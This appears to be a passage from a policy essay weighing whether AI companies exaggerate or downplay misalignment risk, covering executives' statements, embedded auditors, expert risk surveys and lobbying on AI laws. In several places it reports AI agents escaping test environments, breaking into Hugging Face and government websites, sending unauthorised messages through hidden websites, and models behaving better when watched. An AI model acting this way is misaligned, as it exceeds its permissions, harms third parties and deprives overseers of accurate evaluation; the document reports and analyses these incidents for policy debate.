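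Misalignment is on that list, but it would rarely qualify as imminent. A tester can find out whether a model will help with a pathogen by asking it to, but asking a model whether it will escape proves very little. Once an escape is plainly imminent, the government may have no time to block anything. Anthropic may not have chosen the wording for this reason, since Politico reports that it mirrors existing California law and the drafters may have copied it.

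Another complaint is that companies describe misalignment as an ordinary engineering fault, which inspectors can find and engineers can repair before the product goes back on sale. Amodei's November essay comes close to this. Whether people lose control of a model, he writes, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see its inner workings, and whether they will, or must, hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* condensed the passage to the claim that if people lose control, it is because someone made mistakes in training.

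Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, according to a Common Dreams article. The article also mentions industry employees who fear that the newest models are learning to "trick" the people overseeing them. If models behave better when they are being watched, a clean test result may mean only that the model recognised the test.

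Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that alignment techniques, evaluation frameworks, and tools for protecting privacy and reducing bias have an "ulterior function" as "mechanisms of legal influence". A company that can point to technical safeguards can more easily argue that it doesn't need legal safeguards.

Amodei has not always made misalignment sound as routine as a brake fault. In his September essay, he called the agents in the Hugging Face attack a "fanatically devoted collective" and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But in the same essay he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which makes their misbehaviour sound like a reason to keep working on them.

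There is little evidence that Anthropic treats people who expect catastrophe as extreme. In the November essay, Amodei recalls a view he met early in his career, that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with some fixed chance of disaster. He says this was fundamentally the wrong way to look at it. But many people who want a halt also think the odds depend on what people do, which is why they want people to stop. Amodei argues against fatalists and avoids these more awkward opponents, who agree with him that choices matter but want him to make a different one. Still, he doesn't insult anyone, and in September he complained that others accuse Anthropic itself of "doomerism".

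Clearer examples come from outside the AI labs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took a phone call from President Trump on stage at a conference and agreed with him that alarmism about AI had been excessive. Nvidia sells chips, so it has perhaps the most direct interest of the six firms in avoiding a slowdown. Sacks has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

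Companies also invoke the race with China. When Amodei rejected a pause in November, his first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June essay has the same theme and presents AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of nation-states.

The argument for winning the AI race works better for misuse than for misalignment. A hostile government could do a great deal of harm with the best models, so it matters who builds them first. But winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and people worried about misalignment doubt that it can.

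Amodei could reply that a careful developer is more likely than a careless one to stay in control, and that a lead gives developers time to be careful. He does make the second point. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposals, says he wants stricter export controls so that American companies can keep their lead and develop models more carefully. He is using competition with China to argue for going slower, up to a point, while Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. A company that keeps bringing up the race may help Trump's case, even if it doesn't mean to.

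### Auditors in place of a regulator

The best-supported charge in 2026 was that the companies offered auditors they had chosen themselves, when critics wanted a regulator. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. By mid-October, six METR researchers were working inside the company, according to Punto Informatico. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, but banks do not choose their regulators as Anthropic chose METR.

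Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the same point that month. He observed that the US government already had an agency equipped to test these models, but the companies weren't asking it for more oversight. In the Associated Press's paraphrase, they were instead vowing to set their own auditing parameters and pick their own evaluators. He also found it "a little ambiguous" what embedded evaluators would do, and asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence.

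Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluation laboratory that has tested systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Transluce stands to gain when companies hire private evaluators, so pointing to a government agency runs somewhat against his employer's interest. That makes his remark more credible than it would be from a rival developer.

Several current proposals would have governments license private organisations to certify AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier that fails too many models risks losing clients to a more lenient competitor. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot that allows up to five such organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would help a company in court but wouldn't fully shield it. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance,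 because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

Judging the auditors would also be hard. Andrew Strait, who recently left the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that AI has no universal safety-testing standards like those in aviation or finance. Without them, an outsider can't easily tell a lenient auditor from a strict one. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

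By the end of November, Anthropic's position had changed. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's new proposals, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, and the government could block the training or use of a model under certain conditions. States could pass stricter rules, and a company would remain liable for harm even if it had complied with all the rules. Critics can't fairly say these proposals would replace a regulator with friendly auditors. But LawAI's objection would apply again if developers could pick and pay the licensed testers.

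### Whether the remedies match the stated danger

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, signed the *Right to Warn* letter, and now leads an AI safety advocacy organisation. He says he advised Jacob Coxon before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The resignation caused alarm, and the heads of the AI companies responded with their own calls for caution. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that this talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up".

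In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A legislator under pressure to act on AI could vote for that bill. Once a leading company has endorsed "pacing", the same legislator has a milder option that also sounds responsible, so the endorsement could plausibly draw support away from the ban.

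It could also have worked the other way. One researcher's resignation letter is easy to ignore, but much harder to ignore when his former chief executive says the industry must slow down. Kokotajlo offers no evidence that Congress would otherwise have done more, and it is hard to see what such evidence would look like. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, has a different complaint about the same speeches. She thinks they take attention from AI systems that militaries already use to kill people.

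Some campaigners for a halt to AI development direct part of their anger at others who worry about AI risk, whom they consider too polite to the companies. They argue that companies deserve little credit for essays and noncommittal statements, which require almost nothing of them. In their view, the companies' work against misuse roughly matches their rhetoric, but the resources they devote to misalignment do not. That claim needs spending figures, and the campaigners mainly cite the thin funding of an industry body. They have a stronger case that companies control what outside evaluators examine, since companies often set the scope of the evaluations. Under Anthropic's safety policy, full external review becomes compulsory when a model is capable enough and a report is redacted heavily enough, and Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met.

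Proponents of this view argue that a company could present a year without break-ins as progress on alignment when it had only improved its security. The break-ins of 2026 were partly failures of ordinary computer security, because the models got out of test environments that should have held them. If companies strengthen those environments, the break-ins may stop even though the models are no better aligned.

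The campaigners think firms could downplay misalignment to avoid oversight even if the people running them were honest. They suspect that each lab's head believes their own route to very powerful AI is safer than anyone else's. That belief would give them a sincere reason to keep regulators at a distance and reveal no more than they had to.

Amodei's November proposals were a partial test of these suspicions, because they contained actual limits. Several critics thought the limits too weak for the danger he described. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in them would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Westover and Sheffield warned that a system that judges models one by one could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but did not expect Anthropic's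 lobbyists to support a strong version of it. Casar responded that the country should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei's own numbers partly support the critics. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, it would take four to six generations to add up to a year of delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic's self-imposed wait of 14 days is far shorter. At that rate, a year of delay would take 26 generations. Both calculations overstate the delay, since a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

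The waiting period is only one of Amodei's five proposals, however. Another would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The delay could last weeks or years, depending on where Congress put the limits. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

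A mismatch between the danger a firm describes and the rules it proposes is ambiguous evidence, because the theory that firms exaggerate the danger predicts it too. The modest rules Amodei proposes look too weak if he means what he writes, but they may be about right for what he privately believes if he is exaggerating. He may also be asking for what he thinks could pass, since Trump can veto any bill and has called talk of a risk to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

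The main objection to the claim that AI companies downplay misalignment is that they publish unflattering facts about their own models. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the public and to the European Union's AI regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make humans more likely to lose control, and both companies rate such risks in the safety reports they issue with new models. Critics reply that a company can report a bad result without accepting any binding limit, and release the model anyway. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Boeing, which cannot decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly. The public also sees only what the companies choose to disclose, unless somebody else finds the rest. In September 2026, according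 to the Los Angeles Times, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

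## The case that the warnings are sincere, and how outside estimates compare

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the people giving them are afraid. Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, argues for this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls the theories that the warnings are meant for hype, distraction or regulatory capture "clearly false", and says the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He writes that experts with no tie to the big companies worry as much as the people inside them, and that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies to promote.

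### Whether the leaders mean what they say

To show what outside experts think, Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. He also names individual experts. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, though Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

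This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It doesn't establish Alexander's stronger claim, that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. Testing that would require a survey comparing the two groups, and the one he cites probably includes too few people from frontier developers. His list of names also overrepresents alarmed researchers, because those who resign over extinction risk make the news, unlike calm colleagues who stay.

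Early statements are stronger evidence that the warnings are sincere. Alexander traces Amodei's worry to 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, and quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei hoped that rival developers could be brought to cooperate on safety. A wish to raise a share price in 2026 cannot explain an opinion he already held in 2013. But this evidence is about founders, while lawyers and policy staff do most of a company's lobbying, and Amodei's beliefs in 2013 are weak evidence of what those people are trying to achieve.

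David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades older than Anthropic or OpenAI. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mostly desperate. In his view, they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them and would like somebody to defuse the race, but generally don't think anyone can. He also listed less sympathetic motives, including money and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

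Krueger's version is more believable than one in which the executives are simply public-spirited. Still, an idea's age cannot show why a particular executive repeats it.

After Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2025), judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Jack Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He based this on long experience of weighing what companies say and cited no documents. He thinks the two sides disagree about the technology. Sacks sees gradual improvement in systems that still fail at simple tasks, while Clark thinks AI may eventually learn to improve itself. If Albergotti is right, both sides could be sincere. Someone who expects modest progress may find talk of extinction so far-fetched that only a commercial motive seems to explain it.

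### Whether the plot would make sense

The largest technology companies have mostly played down the danger of AI. If warning of extinction were good for business, they would presumably do it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence.

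Some of these men had reasons to dislike talk of AI's dangers, since a slowdown would cost Nvidia chip sales and limits on open-weight release would hurt Meta. The attitude of Microsoft's and Amazon's chiefs is better evidence, because both companies could easily afford to comply with safety rules and, through their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, would share in the profits if those rules kept out competitors. Their attitude is strong evidence against the idea that big technology companies as a group inflate the danger. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses depend far more on frontier models.

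The companies also seem reluctant to let their staff talk publicly about the danger. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that frank interviews about extinction tend to come from former employees, because current ones face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company that wanted to frighten the public would not be "censoring" its own employees. He offers little proof of the pressure, but if it exists, it is evidence that companies downplay the danger rather than exaggerate it, though a company might also just prefer that its chief executive do the talking.

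Extinction warnings have worked badly as a way to get mild rules. A bill to outlaw superintelligence followed in the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes polling in which 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. No AI company would choose that result, but it doesn't rule out that companies issued the warnings to get mild rules. Congress passed no law restricting frontier models in the three years after the 2023 extinction statement, so executives could have concluded that such warnings carried little risk.

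The claim that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms has its own weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. The philosophers ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

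The philosophers find little support for most of this argument. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but probably because they were already rich and powerful. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. The philosophers add that deliberate distraction would be risky, since worried policymakers are likely to regulate more now.

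They concede that executives who push for self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms, and that some priorities conflict. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Much of their evidence consists of single cases from 2024 or earlier, and one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. The analysis also concerns the effects of the talk rather than the motives behind it, so a company might have hoped to distract people even if it failed.

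### Sincere belief and self-serving rules

Even if the leaders believe what they say, they may also want rules that profit them, which would make them both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's account. An executive with no selfish motive is harder to judge. He is terrified of AI, concludes that the world would be safer with only a few developers, counts his own company among the careful ones, and lobbies for a law that leaves only those few. Whether he has captured the regulator depends on whether he is right about safety.

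Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes almost exactly this accusation. The article is openly hostile to the people it calls doomers, but it grants that most of them are sincere. Its complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone having lied, is that they see themselves as the only responsible stewards of the technology and would install permanent gatekeepers against open-source developers and small companies.

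Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI and extinction, also accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried, according to Albergotti. He still calls the company's mission hypocritical, because a safety-minded firm that builds AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

Self-interest can also influence what people believe. Someone who founded a company on the idea that careful developers should lead will find it painful to conclude that nobody should build the technology. It is much easier to believe that the danger is grave and that their company is part of the solution.

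A person's view of the danger also doesn't determine which rules he wants. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue AI. Yet he told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he supports a pause, and he favours taxes and regulation to restrain frontier developers. His main fear is that a handful of companies will hold extreme power over an enfeebled public. Someone who inferred Casper's estimate of extinction risk from the policies he supports would get it badly wrong, and could make the same mistake about an executive.

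### What outside experts estimate

A critic who says a company exaggerates or downplays a risk needs some idea of how large the risk is. AI has never caused an extinction, so the risk can't be estimated from past cases, and critics usually rely on the opinions of people who study the technology but don't sell it.

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey in Portfolio, reports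 a median answer of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Because the question includes permanent disempowerment, the survey gives no figure for extinction alone.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. If every researcher who didn't reply would have put the risk below 10 per cent, the share at or above 10 per cent would fall from 51 per cent to roughly 5 per cent. That is very unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

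A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, raised this objection to the 2023 survey, suggesting that unconcerned researchers may never have opened it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group worked hard to minimise the usual causes of non-response bias. It also compares the survey's 15 per cent response rate with the 4 per cent for a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was about 50 per cent larger.

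That larger survey is probably the one of more than 4,000 researchers that Portfolio cites, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their primary concern. A person can give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something likelier, so the result doesn't refute estimates of that size. AI Impacts' respondents similarly worried more about other dangers. Looking at the next 30 years, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

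Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded, so the 10 per cent figure is a rough indication at best. When AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation instead, the median was 2098, 56 years later.

The survey's thin coverage of frontier developers is partly an advantage here, because it makes the figures more independent of the companies. A bigger drawback is that the answers predate the break-ins of 2026. Cybernews, a technology news outlet, polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought it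 somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is too small, and the phrase "major risk" too vague, for the poll to show whether opinion has shifted.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The answers probably reflect published polls and the choices developers made in training, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are not a neutral estimate of the risk.

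### Coxon, Hubinger and the problem of comparing numbers

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning that increasingly independent AI systems, and later ones able to improve themselves, could escape human control (Social Europe, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*). He said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

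Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

Coxon's remark is testimony that the fear inside the companies is real. But if the people building AI believe it could cause extinction by 2030, their companies seem to be understating the danger by proposing such modest rules. People who resign in protest are likely to be among the most alarmed, so Coxon may have overestimated how many colleagues agree with him. Hubinger's figure is in one way more informative, because he still works at Anthropic and had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

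Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports two lesser-known ones, one from a forecasting tournament and one from a study by MIT researchers.

| Who | Event | Period | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) | Portfolio |
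| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction | This century | Near 3% | IDM |
| 272 experts, MIT study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk | IDM |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next decade | Above 10% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
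| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they describe different events. NDTV presents the MIT study's 10 per cent as less alarming than Hinton's 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. It is less alarming only because the event is much smaller, and could be a series of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The experts in the MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had no shared fear either. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice when they picked their three top concerns, but only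 26.8 per cent chose them.

Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the AI Impacts median, though the two figures are close, because he was talking about extinction alone, within ten years, while the survey's main question set no deadline and also counted disempowerment. His figure is far above the tournament's. But a quarter of the surveyed researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 25 per cent or more, so he isn't obviously outside the range of independent opinion.

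The best outside evidence that companies exaggerate the dangers concerns how fast AI will advance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts predict much slower progress than AI company leaders do when they say superintelligence is imminent. If superintelligence is decades away, extinction within ten years becomes much less likely. But the panel made those forecasts before the models of 2026 existed, and company leaders can see unreleased systems, so they may know more than the panel rather than be exaggerating. The panel was also divided, with disagreement between experts accounting for about half of the variation in the forecasts and the experts' own uncertainty for the rest.

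In September 2026, Bloomberg published an article, also carried in Greek by Insider.gr, on whether AI will kill everyone. Its best answer was that nobody knows, and its second best was that AI probably won't, though the odds remain worryingly high.

### Why a "low" rating and a frightening forecast can both be honest

Anthropic issues a system card, a report on safety tests and remaining risks, with each major model. In its cards of July and September 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment "very low" or "low". Yet the company's head of alignment puts humanity's chance of surviving the decade at less than 90 per cent.

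A system card assesses one company's model, with abilities that testers can examine and safeguards already in place, while Hubinger's forecast covers ten years of models from every developer. Most of those models don't exist yet, and some will probably have weaker safeguards.

A small risk now can also add up to a large one later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. Over ten years the total comes to about 10 per cent, roughly half of it in the final year. Someone who believed this could honestly say both that the present risk is very low and that the coming decade frightens them.

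"Low" may still be the wrong word for such a risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which no regulator would call low for an aircraft or a drug. A company that gives a rating without a number can decide for itself what the word means. The rating's reliability also depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

The reconciliation won't work forever. The decade Hubinger is forecasting includes models that Anthropic will release in the next few years, and if those are as dangerous as he fears, Anthropic should report that in their system cards. A company whose risk ratings stayed low while its staff's forecasts for the same models stayed high would need to explain the discrepancy.

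For now, a company could put the risk at 5 per cent or at 30 per cent and find many independent researchers who agree. A critic therefore can't show exaggeration or understatement from the number alone. The critic needs evidence that the company believes something different from what it says, or that it describes the same model and period differently to different audiences.

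## Which AI laws the firms have supported and opposed

When a legislature takes up a bill, a company has to respond to specific duties for specific firms. If it wants regulation to hold back competitors, we would expect it to ask for bills to cover more firms. If it wants to escape oversight, we would expect it to oppose bills that bind it or seek amendments that reduce its duties.

Until 2025 most of the large developers behaved in the second way. Anthropic was a partial exception, and OpenAI has since endorsed the kinds of laws it used to oppose. The table gives the public positions of five developers, with both the old and new positions where a company changed its own. A dash marks a position that is not established.

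| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (2022–23) | — | Sought amendment | Opposed | Opposed | — |
| EU code of practice under the Act (2025) | Supported | Supported | Supported | Opposed | Supported in part |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendment, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Supported |
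| Preemption, in submissions on the US AI Action Plan (2025) | Silent | Supported | Supported | — | — |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Supported | Supported | — |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Opposed, then supported | — | Mild approval after passage | — |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised, then supported | Supported | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | — |
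| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | — | Supported | — | — | — |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | — | Supported after passage | — | — | — |
| Federal preemption, latest position | Only if stricter state laws survive | Supported once a comprehensive federal law exists | Supported with a light federal law | Supported | — |

Companies sometimes object to AI laws through trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act. In May 2026 it also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Members may disagree with each other, so a trade group's letter is weaker evidence of a company's position than a letter from the company itself.

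Nvidia is missing from the table because its lobbying has mainly concerned exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia was trying to loosen a rule that bound it directly, which resembles corrosive capture. But the rule was mainly about China's access to powerful chips, so the episode is little evidence of whether Nvidia downplays misalignment.

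### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act reserved its strictest duties, such as human oversight, for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022 legislators considered extending those duties to general-purpose models. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing against this. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It thought a separate duty to label AI-generated content would be enough.

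These changes would have narrowed the duties of OpenAI and every competing developer, leaving more of the burden with customers who built products on their models. OpenAI was therefore turning down a possible barrier to competition. The submission fits corrosive capture and counts against the inflation account, at least for OpenAI in 2022.

The paper is weaker evidence that OpenAI was concealing a danger. GPT-3 could not have escaped anyone's control, and someone with no stake in the matter might well have agreed that regulators should look at how customers used it. Still, only eight months after OpenAI sent the paper, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models.

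Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the same part of the Act. The EU still imposed some duties on general-purpose models, and in 2025 it published a code of practice that developers could sign to help show they were complying. OpenAI (2026) says in its public policy agenda that it was the first American company to sign. Anthropic and Google also signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

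### Anthropic and SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and adopt safety protocols before release. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers that did not comply. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that California's version would create legal uncertainty and endanger innovation. Google and Meta also objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

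Anthropic's position was "support if amended". In a July letter to Wiener, it asked California to focus on punishing developers after a catastrophe and to police their precautions much less beforehand. A court could then consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer was to blame. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state office for frontier models. He accepted much of what it asked for, and in August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

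The amendments narrowed Anthropic's duties and its rivals' equally, and did not extend the bill to anyone new. A company seeking a monopoly could have benefited from the original bill's new regulator and its enforcement before any harm occurred, but Anthropic asked for less of both. It might still have expected some advantage from the amended bill, since it had published a safety policy in 2023 and would have looked well prepared in court, but the original bill offered a more direct way to exclude competitors.

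The downplaying account explains the letter better. Punishing a company after a disaster is a poor remedy if the disaster might leave no one alive to sue. Anthropic argued that the science of testing was too new for the state to prescribe the right precautions. That may have been true, but a company that simply wanted to choose its own precautions would make the same argument.

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 even though it would have covered xAI. His support is consistent with sincere concern, since he had warned about AI for years, but he was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, which opposed the bill. xAI later sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy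 group EPIC complained that the new version removed many important testing requirements.

The distraction theory predicts that a firm will support a rule about catastrophes while fighting one about present harms. A firm that sincerely thought catastrophe was the only AI harm that needed its own law would do the same.

### OpenAI's change of position on state laws

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both.

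The request would have left OpenAI with few new duties in California without adding to any other company's. Meta had just refused to sign the European code, so it would have needed an agreement with a federal agency to get the same treatment. OpenAI might therefore have gained a small advantage as well as an exemption. The exemption is the more plausible aim, because any rival willing to make such an agreement could also have been exempted.

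By June 2026 OpenAI supported SB 53 and two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI even pushed to toughen SB 53. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, describes one duty the company had advocated in California in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. If a developer's model bypassed another organisation's security during testing and got into its protected systems, the developer would have to tell that organisation promptly in writing.

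This would add to OpenAI's own duties, and it closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. It doesn't look like an attempt to escape oversight, or to burden start-ups whose models are unlikely to break into other companies. However, OpenAI was under pressure. Reuters had just reported that the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised messages, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The agents had also hijacked a German website, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it, so OpenAI had not fully practised the kind of openness it was asking legislators to require.

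OpenAI's record in Illinois is mixed as well. It backed SB 315, which covers transparency, incident reports and accountability for developers that neglect their safety duties. In the same year it also backed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability if their systems caused critical harm. Supporting both a duty to report and protection from liability fits fairly well with the view that AI companies downplay the dangers of their technology.

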